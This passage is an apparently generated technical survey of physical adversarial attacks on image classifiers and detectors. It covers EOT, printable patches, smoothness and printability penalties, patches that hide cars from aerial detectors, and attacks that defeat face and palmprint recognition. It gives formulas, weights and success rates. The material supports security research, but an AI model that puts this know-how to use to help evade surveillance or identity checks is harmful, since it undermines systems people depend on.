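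These results nevertheless directly answer the doubts of July 2017 by showing that an object can stay adversarial from most sides and under changing light, even after a printer has distorted its colours. They don't measure how much EOT contributed, because the draft compares the altered objects with unaltered ones, not with objects optimised for a single view. The zoom test with the cat is still the best evidence on that point.

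When the classifier missed the target, it often chose something related. After "rifle", its most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labeled the baseball as coffee or a bakery. This suggests that the textures contain features that the classifier links to guns or coffee in general. These tests didn't include other networks, so they don't show whether those networks would link the same features to guns.

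Colour errors were especially hard to handle because they varied from one print to the next. Athalye and colleagues explain that an earlier attack on face recognition, which used printed eyeglass frames, relied on a map of the printer's colours to choose ones that would print properly. That works if the printer always makes the same errors. Athalye and colleagues instead varied the colours at random during optimisation so that the pattern would still work despite colour errors. A non-printability score (NPS) has the same purpose as the colour map.

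The eyeglasses attack and a 2017 attack on stop signs optimised the pattern over a fixed set of photographs. EOT needs no photographs of the target object, but the attacker needs a differentiable simulation of how the object will look. The simulation here was crude but worked in varied settings. Athalye and colleagues stress that EOT guarantees nothing for views outside T, a limitation that later tests in reconstructed scenes examine more closely. They also point out that EOT defeats defences that randomly transform the input.

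### Why wider distributions need larger perturbations

The main drawback of making an adversarial image work under more transformations is that the changes to it become easier to see. Athalye and colleagues note that a larger distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. An image that only has to remain adversarial under rotations of up to 30 degrees needs less change than one that must also withstand shifting and rescaling. Three-dimensional objects generally need larger changes to their texture than flat pictures do.

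A perturbation that works for a wide set of transformations also works for any narrower set within it, so the narrower set never requires a larger perturbation. This reasoning doesn't show how much larger the perturbation for the wide set must be.

A linear model shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose that a perturbation v raises the target's score in pose i by wᵢ · v, where wᵢ is a vector of length 1 that describes what the classifier responds to in that pose. For a single pose, a perturbation of length 1 along w₁ raises the score by 1. If there are ten poses and their vectors are all perpendicular to each other, the shortest perturbation that raises the score by 1 in every pose is the sum of the vectors, which has length √10, or about 3.2. If all ten vectors were the same, a length of 1 would be enough.

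The same square root appears in the flat-boundary bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for perturbations that work across images. In both cases, the required perturbation size depends on how similar the conditions are as well as how many there are. Small shifts and rotations change a coarse pattern much less than a fine one, so there is reason to expect coarse perturbations to need less extra size to withstand them.

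Sometimes no perturbation works, either because the attacker has set too tight a limit on its size or because the distribution of transformations, T, is too wide. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would erase any pattern.

Evidence from object detectors supports the same conclusion. In December 2017, members of the team that had seen no need to worry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). The paper reported patterns and physical objects that fooled the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLO, with the patterns working across whole video sequences. But the perturbations had to be large to generalise in this way.

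### A sticker for any scene

The turtle's altered texture works across views of that one object, so an attacker would have to optimise a new texture for a different object. Universal perturbations work across pictures, but Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that they are not inherently robust to transformations. Park and colleagues later found that targeted universal perturbations have spatial invariance, but this concerns only position, which is one kind of transformation. An attacker who wants a perturbation to work across both pictures and transformations can average over both when optimising it.

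Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did this with a variant of EOT. They also gave up on hiding the pattern. Their patch replaces part of the picture completely, and its pixels can take any value. A random transformation t rotates and resizes the patch p, and an operator A pastes the result into a random picture u at a random location l. The optimiser looks for the patch that does best on average:

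$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{u,\,l,\,t}\left[\log P\left(\hat{y}\mid A(u, l, t(p))\right)\right]$$

The only structural difference from the turtle's first term is that the picture is now also random. Because both the background and the angle vary, the optimiser can't rely on a particular one of either. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the scene in advance and can print the patch once or publish it for others to print.

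When pixel values are unrestricted, a patch has to be larger to work more generally. Brown and colleagues compared three attacks. In the first, they built a patch on a single network and tested it on the same network. In the second, they built one patch on five networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and averaged its success over all five. In the third, a black-box test, they built the patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they used 400 random ImageNet pictures and placed the patch in a random position.

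The patch had to be much larger than the changes that suffice for a single picture, because it had to make an unseen network reliably give a chosen label to any picture, wherever the patch was placed. Brown and colleagues contrast it with an attack that changes one pixel of a 32 by 32 picture, about 0.1% of it, and still fools a classifier on most pictures. That attack is optimised for each picture separately and accepts any wrong label. Because the two attacks differ in so many conditions, we can infer little from the comparison about how much any one condition adds to the size needed.

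As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did much worse than the patches with "toaster" as their target. They explain that a scene may contain several objects but only one label counts as correct, so a network learns to detect the most salient object, and the optimiser can make a patch more salient than any real object. Zhang and colleagues later gave a similar explanation based on dominant features, although theirs concerns faint perturbations spread over the whole picture.

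The best-known result is a photograph of a table with a banana on it. VGG-16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to build the sticker. The sticker had some success against a phone app that they had not used to build it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that its success may have been limited because they did not optimise it for printing. They also advise keeping the printable version within 20 degrees of upright.

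A patch can be much smaller if it doesn't have to work on unseen networks. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used white-box access to Inception v3 to fool it with patches that covered only 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. The patches worked across many pictures and positions. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence for images that contain several patches at once.

### Which kinds of breadth cost most

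In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off. They used Brown and colleagues' method to build patches for 100 target labels on ResNet-50, and tested them on 512 ImageNet pictures. In one experiment they kept the patch size fixed, widened the range of rotations used during optimisation in steps of 36 degrees, and then tested every patch at all angles.

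Patches built on a wider range of angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average, like pattern B in the invented example. Fendley and colleagues suggest that different regions of a patch compete at particular angles. When the average covers few angles, a region can specialise in one of them and be very effective there. With a wide range, the regions have to work together across many angles, which makes the patch less effective at any single one.

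Size had the largest effect. Success dropped sharply once the patch's side was less than 30% as long as the picture's. Patches optimised at large sizes also did better when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues attribute this to individual pixels mattering less at high resolution, which leads the optimiser towards patterns that survive shrinking. A smoothness penalty is meant to have a similar effect, although they didn't use one.

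Fendley and colleagues found that patches optimised at random positions worked almost as well wherever they were placed. Putting them over the parts of the picture that mattered most to the network did not help significantly. This is probably because ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. In the linear model, the vectors for different positions would then have much in common, unlike those for different rotations.

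## A smoothness penalty on patches that hide vehicles from aerial cameras

Fendley and colleagues suggested that large patches survive shrinking because they depend less on individual pixels. A total variation (TV) penalty lets an attacker reduce that dependence directly. Many attacks with printed patches include one, but few researchers have measured how it affects the attack. Woo and Lee measured this for patches that hide cars from a detector in aerial images.

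### From denoising to eyeglass frames

To denoise a photograph with TV, a program looks for an image that stays close to the photograph but has a lower TV score. This removes most of the noise and keeps most outlines.

TV came into neural network research through attempts to find out what a network retains about an image. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) took the numbers a network computes for a photograph and searched for an image that produces the same numbers. Many images do, and some look nothing like a photograph, so they added a TV term to favour natural-looking ones. An adversarial attack uses almost the same calculation, keeping the network fixed and adjusting the pixels. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) still cite this work for the TV term in their attack on face recognition, in *From Pixels to Reality*.

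Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, credit Sharif and colleagues with bringing TV into adversarial attacks. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), which describes the eyeglass attack on face recognition, Sharif and colleagues paired TV with the non-printability score (NPS). Thys and colleagues later used this form of NPS for their person-hiding patch:

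$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{p\in P}\,\min_{c\in C}\,|p-c|$$

Here p is a pixel of the patch P, and C is a set of colours the printer can reproduce. Each pixel adds its distance from the nearest printable colour to the total.

NPS scores each pixel separately, while TV only compares neighbouring pixels, so neither term can replace the other. A checkerboard of two printable colours has an NPS of zero but a very high TV, and a plain sheet of a green that the printer can't mix has a TV of zero but a high NPS.

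### Why a smooth pattern should survive

Researchers give several reasons for the TV term. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, base theirs on the limits of printing. A printer has fewer colours than a screen, so a print has less contrast and may lose local detail. They conclude that the colours of a patch should change gradually, as in a natural image. They model the overall shift in brightness separately, with a gamma curve that replaces each pixel value δ with λδ^γ. During optimisation, they adjust λ and γ to weaken the attack as much as possible, and train the patch to work despite this.

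Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *CBA* that cameras have trouble recording the difference between adjacent pixels of a patch. Bagley and colleagues add that the colours of neighbouring pixels mix when the patch is far away or when software shrinks the picture.

Suppose each camera pixel mixes a 2 by 2 block of patch pixels by averaging them. Every such block of the 4 by 4 checkerboard contains two black and two white pixels, so the camera records uniform grey. The 4 by 4 image with a single edge becomes a black column next to a white one, at full contrast.

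The TV penalty also discourages reliance on single pixels. One white pixel in a black area adds about 3.4 to the TV score, while a white square of 10 by 10 pixels adds about 39.4, or 0.39 per pixel. An optimiser penalised for TV will therefore tend to build its pattern from larger areas, which a speck of dirt or a small colour error disrupts less than it would a single pixel.

Most of these reasons concern what happens to the pattern after it leaves the attacker's computer, so they don't imply that TV should help when a program pastes the patch directly into a digital image.

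### The attack on the aerial detector

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, an object detector that gives each candidate box an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains an object. They used a version trained first on everyday photographs and then on aerial pictures of cars. The attack is white-box. For picture i, the patch P minimises

$$L_i(P) = \max(\hat{S}_i) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

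The first term is the highest objectness score in the picture after the patch is added. Woo and Lee set δ to 0.01 and γ to 2.5 (except in the sweep), in line with earlier work. Bagley and colleagues trace the value of 2.5 to Thys and colleagues, who found it by experiment for a patch carried by a person. During optimisation, Woo and Lee randomly change the patch's scale, rotation, brightness and contrast.

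The experiments used three layouts. The first was a single patch on the car's roof, printed at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The second had three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, and the third had only two strips, one on either side of the car.

The main measure is the average reduction in objectness. If s is the detector's score for a car without the patch and ŝ its score with the patch, the reduction for that car is

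$$\frac{s-\hat{s}}{s}$$

A car whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.18 counts as a reduction of 80%.

### Too little smoothness and too much

Woo and Lee varied γ for the strips around the car. They trained these patches with simulated weather and tested them on aerial pictures with and without it. The table gives the average reduction in objectness.

| TV weight γ | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with weather |
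|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% | 36.76% |
| 1 | 80.79% | 71.32% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% | 71.80% |
| 4 | 76.23% | 69.17% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% | 66.72% |
| 20 | 53.52% | 56.26% |
| 40 | 47.19% | 53.23% |

Strips of random noise reduced objectness by 20.65% on the ordinary pictures. The pattern optimised without the smoothness penalty beat noise by only about 13 percentage points, compared with 60 points for the pattern optimised with a penalty weight of 1.

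This is odd, because an optimiser with no penalty can produce the same smooth patch. The cause must lie in the digital procedure, since the whole sweep took place on a computer. Woo and Lee argue that a patch with too little smoothing lacks the regular structure needed for stable physical deployment, but that can't explain these figures.

A rough patch may overfit the training pictures. Resizing may also play a part. The program pastes the patch into the aerial picture and then resizes the result to 256 by 256 pixels, which can mix neighbouring pixels much as a distant camera does. Detail lost in this step has little effect on the objectness score, so the optimiser may leave it close to random unless TV is added to smooth it. Another possibility is that the search without TV got stuck. Woo and Lee don't report results for the training pictures, which would help to separate these explanations.

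The decline at high weights is easier to explain. A patch of one plain colour has a TV of zero. A pattern lowers the total loss only if it reduces the objectness term by more than γ times its own TV. Objectness can't fall by more than 1, so if we ignore the small NPS term, the best patch satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(P) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The ceiling on TV, in the program's own units, is 1 at γ = 1, 0.4 at γ = 2.5 and 0.025 at γ = 40. The highest weight leaves hardly any room for a pattern, and the patch that Woo and Lee show for γ = 40 is almost uniform in colour.

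This nearly plain patch still reduced objectness by 47%, more than the unpenalised patch did and over twice as much as random noise. Colour alone may therefore account for much of the reduction. Woo and Lee's only control is random noise, and a plain strip would have been a useful second one.

The top of the curve is fairly flat. Weights of 1 and 2.5 differ by 1.4 points on ordinary pictures and by half a point in the opposite direction on pictures with weather. Each setting has only one figure, so neither difference means much. Woo and Lee preferred 2.5 partly because the patch looked less unnatural. They tested no weights between 0 and 1, and the result climbs by 48 points over that range, so the best weight could be well below 1.

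Heavy smoothing weakened the patch less in simulated bad weather. Raising the smoothness weight γ from its best value to 40 shrank the reduction in objectness by 34 points on ordinary pictures and 19 points on pictures with weather. This fits the idea that coarse patterns still work when the image is degraded, although the rough patch at γ = 0 also did slightly better in the weather test than in the ordinary one.

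The sweep covers one detector and one layout, with the NPS weight fixed. Woo and Lee acknowledge that they haven't tested how the two penalties interact.

The tests of printed patches also don't vary the total variation (TV) penalty. The table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, and doesn't make clear which measurements are new. The camera was about 40 metres up in a side street and 60 metres up over a car park. In the side street, cars with a roof patch kept between 20% and 34% of their usual objectness score, while two cars with strips around them kept 43% and 75%.

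In the digital tests, the strips around the car had reduced objectness more than the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make the strips less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car. If printing and photographing can change which of two layouts works better, they might also change which TV weight works best.

### Does simulated weather weaken the attack?

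Woo and Lee also tested whether adding weather to the random transformations makes a patch stronger. For each training picture, the program chose with equal probability among brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change. It applied the effect to the whole picture after pasting in the patch.

The table gives their results on ordinary pictures. The last column is mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. The mAP was 56.22% without a patch. A stronger attack gives a larger reduction in objectness and a lower mAP.

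| Layout | Patch | Reduction in objectness | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Trained without weather | 72.59% | 5.98% |
| Roof | Trained with weather | 53.76% | 4.10% |
| Roof | Random noise | 29.06% | 20.01% |
| Around the car | Trained without weather | 85.51% | 7.46% |
| Around the car | Trained with weather | 79.37% | 4.93% |
| Around the car | Random noise | 20.65% | 27.28% |
| Two sides | Trained without weather | 67.43% | 10.85% |
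| Two sides | Trained with weather | 66.46% | 5.54% |
| Two sides | Random noise | 15.66% | 39.65% |

Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness figures that training patches with weather doesn't help and may weaken the attack. But by mAP, the patches trained with weather are stronger in every layout. The two measures disagree in all six comparisons, including those on pictures with simulated weather. Woo and Lee describe the measures as consistent, which is true for optimised patches against random noise but not for training with weather against training without it.

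A patch can lower a detector's scores by less on average and still hide more cars. Suppose that a detector gives ten cars a score of 0.9 each and ignores any box below 0.5. Patch A lowers every score to 0.4, an average reduction of 56%, and the detector finds no cars. Patch B lowers eight scores to 0.05 and leaves the other two at 0.9. Its average reduction is 76%, but the detector still finds two cars. Weather training might produce patches with a smaller but more even effect, like patch A. Differences in where the detector draws its boxes, or in how many false alarms it raises, could also make the two measures disagree.

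Woo and Lee treat objectness as the main measure because the attack optimises it and because mAP depends on later processing steps. These are good reasons for studying the optimisation, but someone who wants to hide a car would care more about whether the detector finds it, which mAP reflects more closely. The claim that weather weakens the attack is therefore unreliable.

On pictures with simulated weather, the strips trained with weather reduced objectness by 71.80%, compared with 78.02% for those trained without it. This is surprising because the strips trained with weather were tested under conditions that matched their training. Woo and Lee suggest that fog, rain and strong changes in brightness partly hide the patch and make its gradients point in different directions. This might make an effective patch harder to find, but they don't measure the gradients.

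### Palmprints and model aircraft

Other attacks show a similar rise and fall as the TV weight grows. In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a cross-shaped patch that works across many palms and makes palmprint recognition systems misidentify people. They varied the TV weight on a public palm image dataset and measured the ASR on three networks designed for palmprints.

The average attack success rate (ASR) was highest at a smoothness weight of 0.00002. This weight can't be compared with Woo and Lee's because the main losses and the images differ. At higher weights, the ASR fluctuated and sometimes collapsed, mainly because of one network, CO3Net. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong smoothing removes fine structure that the attack needs, since these networks identify people by the texture of ridges and creases. If so, the right amount of smoothness depends on which features the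 target model uses, and a weight tuned on one network could work poorly on another.

Their tests of the attack's components loosely parallel the weather result. Adding random changes in lighting and sensor noise to a basic version of the attack moved the ASR by less than 2 points on each network. A small auxiliary network that adjusts the patch's position, angle, size and brightness to each palm had a much larger effect, raising the ASR from between 36% and 64% to between 90% and 98%. Combining the random changes, the auxiliary network and a term that compares image features brought the ASR above 99% on all three networks. The random changes may still help with a real camera, but Liu and colleagues report these comparisons only for digital images.

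Lian and colleagues varied the weight of the TV penalty in a physical test, so their study checks the usual reasons for the penalty more directly. They printed patterned backgrounds that surround an aircraft without covering it, and photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale. They tested the backgrounds against SSD, the same detector whose gradients they had used to design them. The TV weights were 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150.

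They found that the pattern may lose much of its effect from digital file to photograph if it is made with little or no TV, and that too much TV made it too simple to work well. They chose a weight of 1.5, and in their main physical test with a patch built on SSD, the detector found none of the 18 aircraft. Each non-zero weight they tried was ten times the one before, so the sweep locates the best value only roughly. The photographs were also of models, with much less air between camera and target than in a real aerial picture.

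### Patches on a screen

If the TV penalty mainly compensates for a printer's limitations, an attacker who shows the patch on a screen should be able to drop the penalty, as Leonenkova and colleagues argue. In their attack, a person holds a smartphone near the mouth, and the patch on its screen stops a face recognition camera from identifying them. The researchers built the patches using three surrogate models and tested them on a commercial camera without access to its model.

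They say that smoothness matters less on a screen, and that removing the TV penalty gives the patch more expressive power. Their results don't show that this makes the attack stronger. On the camera, the patch succeeded in 56% of trials with the penalty and 48% without it. On two other face recognition systems, the patch with the penalty also changed the representation of the face slightly more.

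The difference is too small to show that TV helps. Leonenkova and colleagues made five patches of each version for each of five volunteers and tested every patch five times. Each version therefore had 125 trials, with 70 successes against 60. Repeated trials on the same few faces are also weaker evidence than 125 independent trials would be.

Showing the patch on a screen avoids the limits of ink, but the camera still has to record the pattern. Both versions of the patch, with and without the TV penalty, also undergo some smoothing during optimisation. Leonenkova and colleagues optimise the patch at high resolution and shrink it for the surrogate models by median pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its middle value. An isolated extreme pixel hardly affects the median, so even the version without TV can't depend on one.

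Bagley and colleagues also tested their patches on a screen, but they dropped NPS and kept TV. As a control, they made a patch using Thys and colleagues' method without NPS. In a digital test on YOLOv2, the detector's average precision was 24.97% with the original patch, which was made with NPS, and 44.60% with the control. The original patch was therefore the stronger attack, even though the test involved no printing. The test compared only one patch of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance in a single optimisation run.

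### Clusters and other alternatives to TV

An attacker can also keep a patch close to an existing picture. Wang and Wang limit how much each pixel may differ from a real image, so that the patch can pass for a scrawl or a logo. With a limit of 16 and a relative patch size of 0.3, they fooled each of four classifiers on more than 90% of test images. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues place patches along the edges of traffic signs and penalise differences from the sign in colour, texture and frequency content. Both constraints are mainly for concealment, whereas Bagley and colleagues designed theirs to keep the patch effective when its scale changes.

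Bagley and colleagues build the patch from superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. At each training step, an algorithm called SLIC sorts the pixels into K clusters. It measures how far a pixel is from the centre of a cluster in both position and colour:

$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

D_s is the distance in position, D_c is the distance in colour, and ω sets how much position matters. Every pixel then takes the average colour of its cluster.

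The attack needs a gradient through this step, but a pixel's jump from one cluster to another has none. Bagley and colleagues assume that a very small change in colour leaves the clusters as they are. The calculation then becomes simple. If cluster j contains the set of pixels S_j, and g_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clustered colour of pixel k, each original pixel i in the cluster receives

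$$\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{k\in S_j} g_k$$

All pixels in a cluster get the same average gradient, so none can be tuned individually. The clusters can still change shape between steps as the colours change.

Clustering rules out any detail smaller than a cluster, whereas TV only penalises fine detail. An attacker sets the limit through the number of clusters instead of a penalty weight. Bagley and colleagues present clustering as an improvement on TV, which they say only produces smooth gradients of colour, but TV also permits hard edges, as the image with one edge shows.

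In digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters worked poorly, and adding more clusters beyond that did not help further. They also trained clustered patches with TV weights of 0 and 2.5 and found almost no difference on average, whereas Woo and Lee saw a gap of 46 points between the same two weights. The detectors and targets differ, but one plausible explanation is that clustering had already removed the roughness that TV would penalise. Bagley and colleagues still kept the weight at 2.5 for the two patches they took forward, so those patches use both clustering and TV.

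On YOLOv2, the detector whose gradients were used to train them, the two clustered patches lowered average precision to 22.23% and 16.28%. Average precision was 24.97% with the patch by Thys and colleagues and 92.23% with random noise. It was 30.64% with a patch clustered only after training, so the clustering needs to be part of the optimisation. Some of the difference may be because the two clustered patches came from a wide search over settings, while the main comparison was a single published patch.

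The gain on unseen detectors was smaller and less consistent. Both clustered patches beat the older one on six of seven detectors, including Faster R-CNN, where average precision was 68.86% and 71.11% with the clustered patches and 72.55% with the older one. Both did worse than the older patch on the seventh detector, YOLOv5s.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away and at a range of angles. Showing every patch on the same screen avoids differences in printing, pose and placement. The clustered patches usually lowered the detector's confidence more than the older patch did, though the results varied erratically with distance. These tests used the same detector that they had used to build the patches. They also ran physical tests on unseen detectors, but write that the results were not good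 enough to report.

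## Which constraints help when the camera moves

Woo and Lee's sweep of the TV weight used pictures taken from about the same height above one street, so it can't show what happens when the camera moves. Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *AdvScene*. They rebuild a real scene as a 3D model, attach a patch to an object in it, and record the views from which the patch still fools a vision model. They repeat the test with patches made under different constraints. AdvScene only evaluates the patches, which come from standard attack methods.

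### A fixed patch in a rebuilt scene

Photographs of a printed patch are the most realistic test, but someone has to take each one, and doing so from a moving car is slow and can be dangerous. In a driving simulator the camera can go anywhere, but the streets aren't real. The easiest test is to have a program rotate, shrink or warp a flat picture of the patch and paste it into a photograph, but this ignores how the patch sits on a real object.

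AdvScene starts with photographs of an object with no patch on it, taken from many sides. It then uses 3D Gaussian splatting to turn them into a model made of many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. A program can draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.

Yuan and Zhang choose one view, the anchor view, and optimise a patch for it. They then have to put the patch into the 3D model, but they have a picture of the attacked object from only one side, and many 3D arrangements would match it. For example, a sheet of colour floating in front of the object would look right from the anchor view but would seem to slide across the object as the camera moved.

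To rule out such arrangements, they recolour the blobs on the object's surface without moving them, and add a dense layer of new blobs for the patch's fine detail. The new blobs start on a plane fitted to the front of the object and can move only slightly. A first loss compares the drawn image I with the attacked picture I* at each pixel p inside the patch:

$$L_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\|I(p)-I^*(p)\|_1}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

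The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. A matching loss compares everything outside the patch with the unaltered scene, and further terms make the same comparison in other views.

This step can also overfit to the anchor view. When Yuan and Zhang removed the constraint that ties the new blobs to the surface, the average error inside the patch at that view fell from 0.127 to 0.115, but the depth error in other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135.

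### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang describe a view θ by nine settings. Three give the direction in which the camera points (yaw, pitch and roll), three give its position relative to the object (azimuth, elevation and distance), and three give the zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the frame. If S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the operational envelope is the set of views in which it succeeds:

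$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

A patch with a wide envelope is a greater threat than one with the same success at the anchor view and a narrow envelope.

In practice, the envelope is estimated from 2,457 sampled views per scene, which cover nine settings with 91 values each and three noise variants of each value. The main curves vary only one setting at a time, so they leave out most combinations of settings. A patch that still works when the camera moves either back or to the side could fail when it does both.

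A model can also fail without a patch, especially when the object is far away. For attacks that succeed whenever the model misses the right answer, Yuan and Zhang therefore report the attack gain, which is the ASR with the patch minus the failure rate without it. If a detector misses a sign in 30% of distant views without a patch and in 50% with one, the gain is 20 percentage points.

### A check against photographs

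Yuan and Zhang also printed the patches to test whether the rebuilt scenes can stand in for real ones. They used seven scenes with about 305 images each. Three scenes contained a road sign (stop, slow or speed limit), and the others contained a laptop, a binder, a book or an envelope. For each photograph of a patched object, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same position. They designed the attack to make a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, give a chosen label.

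For comparison, they also warped the patch as a flat image to match each view and pasted it into the clean scene. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for all three.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
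| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two success rates. By this measure, agreement with the photographs is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the flat transformations.

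Both figures overstate the agreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall average. If each of the eight groups counts equally, AdvScene is off by 6.3 points on average and the flat transformations by 19.0. AdvScene's lead is therefore wider than the headline figures suggest, but it is less accurate than 99.30% implies. The measure also compares success rates rather than outcomes for individual views. If the attack succeeded in 45 of 100 photographs and 45 of the 100 matching renderings, but never in both for the same pose, the agreement would be 100% even though the outcomes differed in 90 poses.

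The flat transformations fail most clearly in close views from the side, where they predict a 59.85% success rate but the printed patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a flat picture keeps too much of the front-facing appearance that a real patch loses at a steep angle. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 1 to 3 metres the printed patches succeeded in 66.89% of steep views, more often than from the front. The groups probably contain different mixtures of the seven objects.

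At 3 metres or more, AdvScene overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 points, and the flat transformations are more accurate. The object covers fewer pixels at that range, and Yuan and Zhang think this makes small errors in the 3D model or the camera's position matter more. They rely on near and medium distances for the larger study.

### Views around objects and along streets

The larger study used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's collection. Yuan and Zhang tried three attacks on the CO3D scenes: making a classifier give a chosen label, making it give any wrong label, and hiding the object from a detector. They tested only the last of these on the driving scenes.

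Success in the anchor view did not reliably predict success in other views of the scene. Attacks that needed a chosen label had their highest attack success rate near the anchor view, and the rate dropped sharply as the camera turned, moved round the object or changed its distance. Attacks that needed only a wrong label or a missed object worked over a wider range of views, though they also weakened away from the anchor.

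Roll, the rotation of the camera around its line of sight, did much less harm than the other changes. Yuan and Zhang note that it leaves the visible area of the patch almost unchanged. The training may also have helped, since their default EOT rotates the flat image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, which is the same change as roll.

Larger patches had a higher attack success rate, but they still failed when the camera moved too far away or too far to the side. Round and square patches differed little.

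On the streets, the envelopes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so a small move in one direction, but not the other, can turn the sign further from the camera or push it towards the edge of the frame. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also had different envelopes under the same changes of view.

A patch that worked from many views of its own scene didn't become universal across scenes. Yuan and Zhang took patches built for one object, such as a book, and put them on other objects of the same kind in other scenes. The chosen label appeared hardly more often than it did without a patch. This fits the overfitting explanation, because the optimiser used many random versions of one picture and no pictures of other books.

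### The constraints one by one

Yuan and Zhang compared the constraints on CO3D using targeted attacks. They optimised each patch once from the anchor view, then inserted it into the scene in the same way and tested it over the same views. Their default attack combines EOT with three penalties: TV, NPS and a penalty on the size of the pixel changes. They present the results as curves, so this section describes the differences without exact figures.

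The strength of EOT had by far the largest effect.

| EOT setting | Random versions per step | Rotation, each way | Largest shift | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anchor view only | None | None | Fixed | Almost no robustness |
| Weak | 4 | 5° | 3 pixels | 0.95 to 1.05 | Slightly higher ASR |
| Strong (default) | 8 | 20° | 12 pixels | 0.7 to 1.25 | Much wider envelope |
| Very strong | 16 | 30° | 18 pixels | 0.6 to 1.4 | No consistent gain over strong |

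Yuan and Zhang interpret this as a threshold, meaning that the transformations have to be about as large as the changes the moving camera will cause, and that larger ones add little benefit. However, the number of random versions per step also doubles from weak to strong EOT and again from strong to very strong. This improves the gradient estimate, which could explain some of the gain from strong EOT.

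Next they tested parts of EOT separately. A version with only geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) closely matched full EOT across viewing angles. A version with only blur, noise and JPEG compression and one that only lowered the camera's resolution and colour depth both had an ASR close to zero in most views. Full EOT worked over a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone, so the other changes seem to help when combined with the geometric ones.

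These results make sense if each transformation used in training makes the patch robust to one kind of change. The test moves a virtual camera through a still scene, which changes the patch's shape, size and position in the image but adds no motion blur. A patch trained only on blur is therefore trained for a change that hardly occurs in the test.

Flat transformations work well for training a patch, despite doing badly as a test, because the simulated views only have to vary enough to stop the optimiser from relying on detail that works from one position. They don't have to produce the same results as the real views, as they would to predict a success rate.

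The penalties had much less effect. Yuan and Zhang tried NPS weights of 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and the curves stayed close together. Favouring printable colours therefore barely weakened the attack here, but it didn't widen the range of conditions in which the attack worked either. The patches were never printed, so this comparison could hardly measure the main benefit of NPS.

The curves for different size penalties, from none to high, largely overlapped. Yuan and Zhang conclude that an attacker could use the penalty to make a patch less conspicuous without losing much of the envelope.

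TV had a modest effect. Of the weights tested (0, 0.5, 2.5 and 5), the higher ones tended to raise the ASR near the best distance and keep it slightly higher as the camera moved away from that distance. They also brought small gains at viewing angles near the anchor view. The envelope kept much the same shape, and no TV weight made a patch effective from too far away or at too steep an angle.

### Why TV mattered more in the aerial pictures

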